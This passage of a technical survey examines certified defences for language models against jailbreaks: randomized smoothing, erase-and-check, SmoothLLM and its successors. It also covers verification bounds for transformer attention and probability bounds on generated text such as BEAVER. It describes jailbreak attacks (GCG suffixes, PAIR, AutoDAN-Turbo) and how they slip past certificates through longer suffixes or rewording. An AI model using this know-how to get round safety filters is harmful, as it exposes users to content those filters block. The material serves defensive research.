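Gaussian noise can be added to numbers but not to words. The argument does not depend on Gaussian noise, however, and *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) restates it for noise of any kind. The proof needs a random way of altering inputs and a bound on how much the distribution of altered copies shifts when an attacker changes the original.

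One method for text replaces each word with a random choice from its list of synonyms, repeats this many times, and takes a vote among the model's labels. Suppose every list has four words, and an attacker swaps a word for one whose list shares three of those four. The random choices for the old and new words can then coincide three-quarters of the time, so the swap changes any label's share of the vote by at most 0.25. If the winning label started with 95%, it keeps at least 70% after one swap and at least 51% after two (0.95 − (1 − 0.75²)). After three swaps the guaranteed share is only 37%, which is not a majority, so the label is no longer certified.

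Small edits are a reasonable model of an attack on a film-review classifier. For chatbots, the main concern is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that a jailbreaker does not need to hide the changes and can append a string longer than the request.

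Deletion schemes protect against arbitrary changes to a limited number of tokens. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) make many copies of a prompt, each showing the model only a random subset of the user's tokens, and decide whether to refuse by majority vote. Suppose a harmful prompt has 100 tokens, each copy keeps 20, and the model refuses 99% of the copies. If an attacker alters two tokens, 64% of the copies contain neither of them and are therefore unaffected. At worst, the model stops refusing the other 36%, which leaves 63% refusals. With three altered tokens the guaranteed share falls just below half, so the certificate covers at most two, while known automated attacks append around 20.

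Cheng and colleagues print a condition that is much easier to satisfy. Let P be the probability that a copy contains no altered token. Their condition for the vote to stand is pA − pB > 1 − 2P. The argument above requires pA − pB > 2(1 − P), because the winner can lose a share of 1 − P while the runner-up gains the same amount. In the example, the printed condition certifies up to 18 altered tokens. At that point almost 99% of copies contain at least one altered token, and the model could comply with all of them, so a radius calculated from the printed condition is not a proven guarantee.

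The error does not affect their measurements. On Llama 3, an open model from Meta, they report that their method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless prompts. These results required additional training, because the model has to infer a prompt's subject from a fraction of its words. They also describe the certificate as deterministic, although it uses a sampled estimate of pA with a confidence level.

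### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues certify against appended text without randomness. Their procedure, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, a program that labels a prompt as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

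Suppose a harmful request has 15 tokens and an attacker appends 12 more, with d = 20. Deleting the last 12 tokens leaves exactly the original request. If the filter flags that request, erase-and-check also rejects the attacked prompt, whatever the 12 tokens are and however the attacker found them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 21 runs of the filter cover all of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of length 20.

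The guarantee also makes certified accuracy easy to measure, because it is at least the filter's accuracy on unattacked harmful prompts. When Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter, it flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test prompts. Without erase-and-check, an attack using 20 adversarial tokens made the DistilBERT filter label every harmful prompt as safe. Erase-and-check prevents this loss of accuracy for any suffix up to the limit.

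Erase-and-check guarantees nothing for harmful requests that its filter misses, with or without an attack. The Llama 2 filter misses 8% of them. The score of 120 out of 120 comes from a sample, and supports a true detection rate of at least 97.5%, with 95% confidence, for requests of the same kind.

Each additional check makes it more likely that a safe prompt will be rejected, because one flagged version is enough to reject it. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of texts, independently each time, would reject 19% of safe prompts after 21 checks. In practice the errors are far from independent, and with d = 20 the procedure accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

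If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the procedure has to try deleting every possible subset of up to d tokens. With DistilBERT, the average time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for two tokens to 28 seconds for six. Kumar and colleagues suggest checking a random selection of the shortened prompts when speed matters more. In their tests, this caught over 90% of attacked prompts while checking 30% of the shortened ones, but it provides no certificate, since the selection may miss the prompt with exactly the attacker's tokens removed.

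An attacker can also use a prompt outside the certified set, such as one with a suffix of d + 1 tokens or one that rewords the request, because no deletion restores the original. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested erase-and-check against AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that combines persuasive strategies in ordinary language. The attack succeeded on 37% of harmful requests to Vicuna, an open chatbot, and 40% of those to GPT-3.5. These results don't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover rewording. The same tests found a larger loss of usefulness for ordinary users than Kumar and colleagues had, with the share of harmless instructions that Vicuna followed correctly falling from 38% to 19%.

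### SmoothLLM and its premise

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) takes a vote over the chatbot's responses, whereas erase-and-check only accepts or rejects a prompt. The method makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each, and collects the responses. A judge, serving as an oracle, marks each response as objectionable or not. If more than half are objectionable, the system returns one of those. Otherwise, it returns one of the others.

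Let α be the probability that a single altered copy leads to an acceptable response. The copies are independent, so the number of acceptable responses follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin:

P(attack fails) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 10 copies and α = 0.8, the formula gives 0.994, counting a five-five tie as a success for the defence. But voting amplifies the tendency of the individual copies, so it can also weaken the defence. With 10 copies and α = 0.4, the attack fails only 37% of the time, compared with 40% for a single copy.

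The guarantee therefore depends on α, which depends on the attack. To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that an adversarial suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change. Then α is the probability that the random changes alter at least k characters of the suffix, which can be computed by counting. In a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, 24 random changes alter at least six characters of the suffix with probability 0.98.

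They call the assumption simplifying, and support it with measurements on suffixes from GCG, an automated search that produces apparent gibberish. Without a defence, these suffixes worked 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Randomly replacing 10% of their characters reduced both rates to below 1%. The defence also moderately reduces quality. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of characters and using 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%.

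Less than 1% is not zero, though, and the certificate assumes zero. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how the success of attacks on Llama 2 falls as more characters change, and fitted the curve

success rate ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The suffix's success rate levels off at 1.3% when scattered characters are replaced and at 4.3% when a block of consecutive characters is replaced, so no value of k satisfies the original premise. The paper instead uses the weaker premise that a suffix with at least k changed characters still works with probability at most ε. For ε = 0.05, the curve gives a k of at least 5.49, which rounds up to 6. Each copy of the 240-character prompt is then safe with probability at least 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. The paper recommends 10 copies to reach a 95% guarantee.

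The binomial formula would give 99.5% for two copies and 99.998% for ten. These figures are a reason to be suspicious of the inputs. The premise concerns one suffix at a time, whereas the curve gives a success rate across many attacks. A 5% rate could mean that every attack survives one perturbation in 20, or that one attack in 20 survives every perturbation and the rest survive none. In the second case, the vote stops 95% of attacks however many copies are used.

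### The 2026 version

Replacing characters at random produces text unlike anything the model saw in training. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), a successor to SmoothLLM, therefore uses changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases. Lin and colleagues combine the two ideas. They damage each copy of the prompt, repair it by rewriting, and then take a vote over the model's answers.

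Their theorem states that the defence works with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N))

where ε is now the permitted failure rate of the whole defence. For 10 copies and ε = 0.05, a single copy has to be safe with probability 0.89. The bound is valid, but looser than they claim, since the exact binomial sum needs only about 0.70. More importantly, it takes for granted what a user would want to know. If the model refuses most of the altered copies, then most votes end in refusal. To get from there to a statement about how much damage is enough, they assume that α rises by at least a fixed amount for every extra percentage of altered text. They call this amount a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, and does not force it to change at all.

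Their experiments show how often the condition fails. These are the success rates of three attacks on Vicuna, and the share of harmless instructions it followed correctly:

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Damage and repair (best variant) | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

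PAIR uses one language model to rewrite a request until another complies. The new method is clearly better than SmoothLLM on every measure, and hardly reduces usefulness. But it still lets through 38% of PAIR attacks, and α is too low for the theorem to give a guarantee.

### Measuring an attacker in advance

Cohen and colleagues also rely on a measured number, but their certificate deserves more trust because they measure pA on the image in question, using noise they draw themselves. The theorem then covers every attack within the radius, and no later attack can change pA. In erase-and-check, the corresponding measurement is the filter's classification of the original request. SmoothLLM and its successors instead measure how prompts written by the attacker respond to perturbation.

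An attacker who knows about the vote can look for prompts that survive it, and then the prompts that reach the system are no longer a random draw from the attacks in the study. Robey and colleagues tested this by adapting GCG to target a simplified stand-in for their defence, and the resulting suffixes were no stronger than the ordinary ones. This is useful evidence about one search method, but it doesn't extend easily to PAIR or AutoDAN-Turbo, because their prompts are readable sentences, which usually keep their meaning after a few typos. Kumarappan and Mehrotra exclude attackers who adapt to the individual perturbed copies, and note that their curves may not hold beyond the attacks and the 7-billion-parameter models they tested.

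A supplier could still state the result accurately: "If the attack succeeds on at most 7% of perturbed copies, ten copies will stop it with probability above 99.9%." The arithmetic is correct, but the 7% condition has to be tested again for each newly published attack.

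## What has been verified about transformers themselves?

Several groups have extended verifiers built for image classifiers to work on transformers. The main obstacle is attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens.

The network represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding. An attention head multiplies each token's list by fixed parameters to get three shorter lists: a query q, a key k and a value v. For the token at position i, the head then does the following:

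1. It gives each token j a score sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and d is their length.
2. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, the same formula that turns a model's scores into token probabilities: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ).
3. It returns the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ.

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads of dimension d = 64.

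### Why attention is harder to bound than a ReLU layer

Attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, first queries by keys and then attention weights by values, whereas a ReLU layer multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed parameters.

Suppose a single input x, between −1 and 1, serves as both the query and the key. The score is x², and its true minimum is 0. The interval method uses only the fact that both factors lie between −1 and 1, so its lower bound is −1. A CROWN-style verifier needs a linear bound. If q lies between qL and qU, and k between kL and kU, then neither (q − qL)(k − kL) nor (qU − q)(kU − k) can be negative. Multiplying out gives two candidates:

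qk ≥ kL·q + qL·k − qL·kL

qk ≥ kU·q + qU·k − qU·kU

When q and k both lie between −1 and 1, the two linear lower bounds on their product are −q − k − 1 and q + k − 1. If q and k both equal x, each bound can fall to −3, which is looser than the −1 given by plain intervals. Each attention score in GPT-2 is a sum of 64 such products, and each head computes about 500,000 scores for a 1,000-token prompt.

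Bounding each softmax weight separately introduces further error because it ignores the constraint that the weights add up to 1. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with three tokens whose weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. Considered separately, these ranges allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But the three lower limits add up to 1, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token clearly has the largest weight.

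Layer normalisation, which most transformers apply in every layer, subtracts the mean from a token's numbers and divides them by their standard deviation. If the bounds on those numbers allow a standard deviation near zero, the bounds on the result become extremely wide. When Zhang and colleagues pushed plain interval bounds through the first layer of BERT-tiny, a text classifier with two layers and 4.4 million parameters, the bounds came out about 10¹⁵ wide. Whatever the input, the d normalised numbers have mean zero and their squares add up to at most d, so none can exceed √(d − 1) in size. For GPT-2, which keeps 768 numbers per token, this limit is 27.7. The limit stops the bounds from growing so wide, but it is usually far too loose to prove anything by itself. Many of the transformers that researchers have verified do not use standard layer normalisation.

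All these errors feed into the next layer. Zhang and colleagues tested a four-layer transformer with eight numbers per token to see whether small input changes could alter which token a head attends to most. For changes within a radius of 0.005, attacks failed to alter that token in 95% of cases in the third layer and 80% in the fourth. Bounds carried from layer to layer proved that it could not change in 12.5% of cases in the third layer and 0% in the fourth.

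In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) traces the difficulty of certifying attention to the query-key product rather than the softmax. With a fixed query, an algorithm can efficiently find the exact worst case for one head. If the query can also vary and each token ranges over a box, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens.

### Tighter bounds for the product

In 2020 Zhouxing Shi and colleagues extended CROWN-style linear bounds to transformers, always using the first of the two inequalities above. DeepT, a verifier from 2021, used zonotopes instead. A zonotope is a central point plus a set of fixed directions, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. Tokens that share a coefficient vary together.

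Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use both inequalities. Any weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. In the example, giving weight α to the second inequality yields

qk ≥ (2α − 1)(q + k) − 1

which with α = ½ is −1, a large improvement on −3. The larger of the two bounds equals the first plus a ReLU of their difference, so choosing α amounts to choosing the slope of the line under a ReLU. The verifier can therefore tune it by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does.

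Liu and colleagues tested this on ten sentiment classifiers with one to six layers, including the four-layer TinyBERT. In each test, they let one word's embedding vary and measured the largest radius the verifier could certify. With one layer, the new method did about as well as the 2020 one. With six layers, the certified radius was up to 3.6 times as large, and on TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times. These are the best cases among 140 tests per model, and a ratio to an older verifier does not show whether either radius is large enough to matter. The standard models also used a simplified normalisation that does not divide by the standard deviation.

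Zhang and colleagues instead keep the product as a quadratic expression, using a generalised zonotope, whose coefficients can be multiplied together. In the example, the score remains x², which is never negative, so the lower bound is exactly 0.

Ataei uses conic programming, a form of convex optimisation, to bound a head's attention weights and values jointly. When the perturbation radius halves, a head's output can move about half as far. The error of an interval bound also halves, so interval bounds overestimate the movement by the same proportion at every small radius. The error of Ataei's bound falls to a quarter. Ataei's bound was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN on every head of GPT-2, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. But each certificate covers only one head's output under small changes to that head's input, and none covers GPT-2's output.

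### Transformers in the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 included two vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. The α,β-CROWN team proposed them and kept them small to make verification feasible. According to Ladner and colleagues, one has two layers and the other three, and both have three heads. The models divide each 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 photograph into 4 and 16 patches. They use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. In a trained network, batch normalisation only multiplies by and adds constants, which a verifier can handle exactly.

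The allowed change per pixel value is 1/255, and the networks classify 59.8% and 62.2% of unperturbed images correctly. At twice that radius, the convolutional networks from certified training reached over 83%. The team dropped images for which a strong attack found a counterexample or a simple CROWN-like method easily found a proof, and kept 100 per network, so the share of these questions that a tool settles is not a certified accuracy. Because the filtering removed nearly all known counterexamples, the benchmark may also fail to reveal when a tool wrongly reports a proof.

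The sentence classifiers in the competition's safeNLP benchmark are not transformers. Each has about 4,000 parameters, a hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and 30 inputs that together represent a whole sentence. A proof covers a box of these representations but not the separate encoder that computes them, so it applies to a reworded sentence only if the encoder places that sentence inside the box.

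### What a box in embedding space contains

For transformers, the usual perturbation set lets every number in a token's embedding change by up to ε. Users can't make such changes, because they type tokens and each token has one fixed embedding. Zhang and colleagues compared all 30,522 tokens in BERT-tiny's vocabulary. Even the two closest differ by 0.030 in at least one number, and for a typical token the nearest neighbour is 0.106 away. Most of their certificates for this model use an ε of 0.002 or less, which is too small to reach any other token's embedding.

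A box that small contains no prompt that anyone could type except the original, and running the model once shows how it responds to that. The certificate is useful against someone who can feed numbers directly into the first layer, as in prompt tuning, where software optimises the embeddings.

A box large enough to include a paraphrase can also include sentences with a different meaning, and it still excludes paraphrases of a different length. "Ann outran Bob" and "Bob trailed Ann" mean the same thing. A box that contains both must let the first word range from "Ann" to "Bob", the second from "outran" to "trailed", and the third from "Bob" to "Ann". It therefore also contains "Bob outran Ann", which means the opposite, so a model that correctly identifies the faster runner cannot give the same answer throughout the box. The box also excludes "Ann was faster than Bob" because it covers only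 three-word sentences.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a set containing five paraphrases of equal length and every weighted average of their embeddings. This set was up to 3,500 times as wide as their usual box. On BERT-tiny, they certified the most-attended token for 43–57% of positions in one first-layer head and 0–57% in the other, depending on the sentences. These results do not certify the classifier's output. The set also covers only paraphrases that someone has already written, and running the model on each of the five would show how it classifies them.

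### GPT-2's next token

The largest language model in this work is GPT-2 itself. Zhang and colleagues took 50 prompts and asked whether GPT-2's most probable next token stays the same when all the embeddings in the prompt may vary:

| Radius | Reported as certified | No counterexample found by attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

The method approximates the whole network near the prompt by a linear function, with an allowance for the error of the approximation. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, too many to approximate every score this way, so the method does it only for the 20 highest-scoring tokens. For every other token t it uses the inequality

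change in the score of t ≤ ‖wₜ‖ × R

where ‖wₜ‖ is the length of the token's list of output parameters and R is the furthest that the network's final internal vector can move anywhere in the box. If even the largest possible increase leaves t below the winner, t cannot overtake it.

The inequality is correct, but R has no proven value. Zhang and colleagues estimate it by drawing 20 perturbations, measuring the largest movement among them, and doubling it. They first multiplied by 1.5, but an attack changed the next token for two prompts that the method had certified. They raised the factor to 2, which cut the method's success rate at radius 0.002 from 54% to 40%. With the new factor, they found no attack that contradicted a certificate. But they chose the factor to remove failures among these same prompts, so this result is weak evidence that the certificates would hold for other prompts.

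No fixed factor turns the largest of 20 samples into a guaranteed maximum. For example, if a function adds up 6,144 input numbers, as many as eight GPT-2 tokens have, and each can move by ε in either direction, the sum changes by 6,144ε when they all move the same way. If each moves up or down by ε at random, the sum typically changes by about 78ε, and 20 tries will rarely produce more than 250ε. Doubling that gives 500ε, less than a tenth of the true maximum. GPT-2's true R may be much closer to the estimate, but the method doesn't prove that it is.

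The allowance for error in the linear approximation also comes from sampling, at 30 nearby points. For the method to be sound, this allowance has to be at least as large as the true error. Zhang and colleagues derive a proven bound on the error and argue that the method is sound because the sampled values lie below it. This doesn't follow, because a value below a valid upper bound can still be smaller than the true error. In a small four-layer transformer, the sampled values were at most 1.33% of the proven bound. If the method used the proven bound, which is at least 75 times larger, probably few if any of the certificates would hold.

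So nobody has shown that this procedure is sound, and the 98% is the share of prompts that passed a demanding test. The 98% is not a statistical guarantee either, because random samples can show that large movements are rare within the box, but not how large the largest one is.

The results for individual attention heads raise a more basic doubt about whether the certificates are sound. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a first-layer head in GPT-2 always gives at least a fifth of its attention to the token it attends to most on the original prompt. At radius 0.005, they report certificates for 85.4% of 480 cases, but the property held under attack in only 44.8%. Each successful attack is a counterexample, so unless the two figures measure different things, at least 195 of the certificates are false. The same conflict appears at a smaller radius, where they explain that the attack breaks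 the property in cases their method certifies. This can't happen with a sound verifier. The sampled allowance for linear approximation can't be the cause, because the first layer doesn't need it.

### A circuit rebuilt so that a solver can check it

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, changed the model to obtain an exact proof about its behaviour on the task of closing a quotation with the mark that matches the opening one, single or double. Somani trained a model of GPT-2's size with a variant of the ReLU in place of GPT-2's smooth activation function and sparsemax in place of softmax. Like softmax, sparsemax produces weights that add up to 1, but it is piecewise linear, so a solver can treat it case by case. Somani then removed all 25 layer normalisations through further training. The final loss on web text was 3.206, slightly higher than the 3.134 of an ordinary model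 trained on the same data.

Somani then replaced attention heads with short programs that select tokens by their identity and position, which eliminates the query-key product. In an earlier trial on a model with about 8,000 parameters, retraining had restored the model's behaviour by routing information around the program, so a proof about the program would not have explained that behaviour. To prevent this in the large model, Somani froze all parameters except those that read the programs' output.

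The solver checked a circuit with three connections, from the embeddings to one ordinary layer, from that layer to a program head, and from the head to the output scores, with all other contributions set to zero. For each of 1,280 fixed prompts, the solver proved that the circuit favours the correct mark, and that it still does after any change of up to 0.01 in each number of the final internal vector. The check took 67 seconds in total.

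Running the circuit 1,280 times would give good evidence for the first property, but the second covers infinitely many vectors. Its proof is short because the score difference between the two marks is a linear function of the final vector. The smallest change per number that could reverse the choice is

radius = (score difference) / (sum of the absolute differences between the two marks' output parameters)

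and its lowest value across the prompts was 0.01515.

The small trial model also indicates what makes ordinary transformers computationally hard to verify. With a solver-friendly form of normalisation, the solver needed about 113,000 logical statements per connection. Removing normalisation reduced this to 66,000. When a program also replaced the query-key products, the figure was 31,000, though this was for a slightly different circuit.

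Somani states that the result applies to a constructed artifact, not the unmodified model. The proof compares only the two quotation marks, so a third token could have the highest score. The solver also found a counterexample outside the 1,280 prompts. For the very similar task of closing brackets, no small circuit was exact on new prompts, and the circuit that worked kept all 144 attention heads.

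### From one token to a whole response

If someone proved a value for R and repaired the rest of the GPT-2 method, a certificate would establish that tiny changes to one prompt's embeddings don't change the most probable next token. If the sampler always picks that token, guaranteeing that a 100-token response stays the same would take 100 certificates, one for each step. With a success rate of 98% per step and independent steps, 13% of responses would pass all 100. At 92%, about one in 4,000 would.

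At temperature 1, even 100 certificates that the most probable token stays the same would not determine the response. That token's probability could fall from 0.9 to 0.4, which would still be the highest, while the probability of a token that begins a home address rises from 0.001 to 0.3.

Fixed wording is also the wrong goal for the hospital in the earlier example. Its chatbot can vary the wording of its refusals without harm, yet it would pass the test if it answered every version of the question with Dr Osei's address in the same words.

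## What can be proved about the text a language model generates?

The hospital wants to know how likely its chatbot is to reveal an address, in any wording. To prove this probability, a verifier has to account for every response the chatbot might write, because thousands of differently worded replies can contain the address and thousands more can be harmless.

### Why "never" is the wrong claim

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, each computed in one forward pass, a single run of the network on the prompt and the text so far. The softmax formula computes these probabilities from exponentials, which are never zero. So at any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of coming next, and every response within the length limit has some chance of appearing. If an address takes 12 tokens and the model gives each a probability of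 one in 100,000, the probability of that address is 10⁻⁶⁰.

So "the chatbot never outputs this address" is false for every model that samples without excluding any tokens, however well its developers trained it. Computers round extremely small probabilities to zero, but a safety claim shouldn't rest on rounding. A sampler that excludes some tokens can make the statement true, but then the proof is about the sampler's restriction. For unrestricted sampling, the claim has to be that the probability of outputting the address is below some number.

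How small the probability of a violation needs to be depends on how often people use the system. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) defines this probability for each prompt and notes that small risks per query can add up over repeated use. If a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a leak each time and patients send it 10,000 times, the chance of at least one leak is 63%.

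### Searching the tree of responses

BEAVER, which Wadhwa and colleagues released in December 2025 and have since revised, computes proven bounds on the probability that the response to one prompt satisfies an oracle. It stores the responses it has explored in a token trie, a tree that starts from the empty response and adds one token with each branch. The probability of reaching a node is the product of the token probabilities on the way to it. The leaves of the tree make up the frontier. Some are finished responses that have passed or failed the oracle, and the rest are unresolved. BEAVER repeats these steps:

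1. Pick the unresolved leaf with the highest probability.
2. If the response is unfinished, run one forward pass and add a leaf for each possible next token.
3. If the response is finished, run the oracle on it and record a pass or a fail.
4. Update the bounds. The probability of a satisfying response is at least the total probability of the passed leaves, and at most 1 minus the total probability of the failed ones.

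Suppose the hospital's list of addresses includes a house called Elmside, and someone asks where Dr Osei lives. For the first token, the network gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, "Elmside" 0.05, and all other tokens 0.05 together, with none of them above 0.02. The search could then go as follows.

| Leaf chosen | Probability | What BEAVER does | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
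| (empty response) | 1 | Adds "Sorry" 0.9, "Elmside" 0.05, others 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| "Sorry", unfinished | 0.9 | Adds "Sorry", finished, 0.855 and others 0.045 | 0 | 1 |
| "Sorry", finished | 0.855 | Records a pass | 0.855 | 1 |
| "Elmside", unfinished | 0.05 | Adds "Elmside", finished, 0.04 and others 0.01 | 0.855 | 1 |
| "Elmside", finished | 0.04 | Records a fail | 0.855 | 0.96 |

Three forward passes are enough to prove that the chatbot keeps the address private with a probability between 0.855 and 0.96. The difference of 0.105 is the total probability of the unresolved leaves, which might all be harmless or all be leaks.

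The bounds are valid at every step because the probabilities of the leaves always add up to 1. Expanding a leaf divides its probability among its children without changing either bound, and each verdict from the oracle can only narrow the gap between the bounds. The user can therefore stop at any time and still have valid bounds.

BEAVER can save work when no later token can undo a violation. A response that begins with "Elmside" will always contain it, so the verifier could have rejected the whole branch at once, saving a forward pass and lowering the upper bound to 0.95. A modern vocabulary can have around 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER also drops unlikely ones, keeping at most 500 per expansion. It adds the probability of everything it drops to the upper bound, as if all those responses might pass.

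The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the search ends when no unresolved leaf has a probability above ε. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no order of expansion reaches this point in fewer forward passes than always expanding the most probable leaf. A response never becomes more probable as it grows, so every verifier has to expand all the unfinished responses above ε, and this order expands nothing else. Other orders may still be better for reaching a verdict. In one of their comparisons, a rule that favours branches where violations have already been found proved 73 of 300 prompts safe instead of 54, but used 30% more forward passes.

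### What BEAVER certified

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, using 300 prompts for each. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with instructions that push the model to misbehave.

- *Privacy.* The model sees five people's names and email addresses, then a sixth name, and has to supply the address. A response of up to 16 tokens fails if it contains a listed address from the leaked archive of the energy company Enron.
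- *Secure code.* The model continues a C or C++ program from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure. A response of up to 32 tokens fails if a rule-based detector finds an insecure pattern.
- *Toxicity.* The model finishes a provocative sentence, again in up to 32 tokens. The response fails if a classifier gives any part of it, read from the start, a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

A prompt counts as risky if BEAVER proves that more than 10% of the response probability violates the oracle, safe if it proves that at most 10% does, and open otherwise. The table gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts in that order.

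| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Of the 4,500 verdicts, 52% are risky, 24% safe and 24% open. The size of the model hardly affects the computation a proof needs, since BEAVER treats the network as a black box that returns probabilities. Verifying a prompt took about two minutes for secure code and toxicity, and 3.5 seconds for privacy. BEAVER is an advance on methods that analyse a transformer's layers, which have trouble verifying even a single next token from GPT-2.

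A chatbot that revealed an address in one reply out of 11 would still be labelled "safe". Under a much stricter threshold, BEAVER would certify fewer prompts as safe, because its search often leaves too much probability unresolved. On toxicity, the average bounds for Qwen3-4B were 0.684 and 0.908. To prove that violations make up less than 0.1% of responses, BEAVER would have to resolve at least 99.9% of the probability. Making ε ten times smaller takes five to seven times as many forward passes. On secure code with the same model, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average number of forward passes from 219 to 6,126, and the average gap between the bounds was still 0.153.

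The bounds also take the network's probabilities as given. In theory these are fixed for a given prompt, but the software serving the model returned slightly different values across runs, and three to six of the 300 verdicts differed between repeated runs with the same settings. Strictly speaking, each certificate holds only for the probabilities the server returned in that run.

### Why long answers are hard

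The limits of 16 and 32 tokens keep the search feasible. Suppose a model gives its most likely next token a probability as high as 0.9 at every step. Its most likely 16-token response then has a probability of 0.19, and its most likely 32-token response 0.03. For 500 tokens, or about a page of text, the probability is 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³.

With ε = 0.001, BEAVER would abandon even the most likely of these responses after 66 tokens. If it continued, it would need more than 10²² finished responses to account for 90% of the probability, which would take about two million years at a billion responses per second.

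Proving that a prompt is safe is much harder than proving that it is risky. If responses with a slur in the first ten tokens have a total probability of 15%, a search can prove that the prompt is risky without examining the rest of those responses. To prove that the prompt is safe, the search has to follow responses to their end, because an insult could come in the last sentence.

Wadhwa and colleagues found a small version of this problem when they tested two reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. These chains are too long to search exhaustively, so the researchers sampled 50 for each prompt and used BEAVER only on the short answer that follows. On the toxicity task, one model decided to refuse in 103 of its chains, and BEAVER certified the answer as risky after 6 of these and safe after 45. The other model decided to refuse in 301, and BEAVER certified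 the answer as risky after 9 and safe after 1. Most of the remaining answers from both models were left open, because a model can phrase a refusal in many ways and each phrasing falls below the tolerance.

They also looked for answers that depart from the reasoning. On secure code, 22% of one model's chains with an apparently clean draft led to an answer certified as risky, as did 49% of the other's. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line, so the reasoning gave no warning of the insecure code, but the answer did not contradict the reasoning either.

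### Model checking

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) adapts probabilistic model checking, an established technique for verifying communication protocols and other random systems. For a system that moves between states with known probabilities, a probabilistic model checker calculates the chance that the system ever reaches, or always stays within, a given set of states. The paper's tool, LLMCHECKER, treats each partial response as a state. From each state, it follows the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α or it has taken k of them, and assigns the remaining probability to a dead-end state.

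One test examined Mistral-7B's five-token continuations of "The player won because", with α = 0.8 and k = 15. The calculated chance was 3.65% for a continuation that leans towards male terms and 0.30% for one that leans towards female terms. Calculating the male figure alone required 255,085 states and about 13 hours.

Both numbers are exact for the shortened process but only lower bounds for the model itself. If the tool keeps 80% of the probability at each of five steps, it discards 67% in total, and more is lost if continuations reach the 15-token limit before they finish. The discarded continuations could favour either gender by far more than three percentage points. BEAVER adds the discarded probability to its upper bound, which makes this uncertainty visible.

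Model checking is better suited to a system that produces many short outputs in a row. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies it to a language model that plays small games. On each turn, the prompt describes the current position and the model outputs an action. With a fixed random seed, the model always outputs the same action in the same position. The paper's tool therefore needs to query the model only once per reachable position, and the model checker can then calculate the outcome over all possible games, however long they last.

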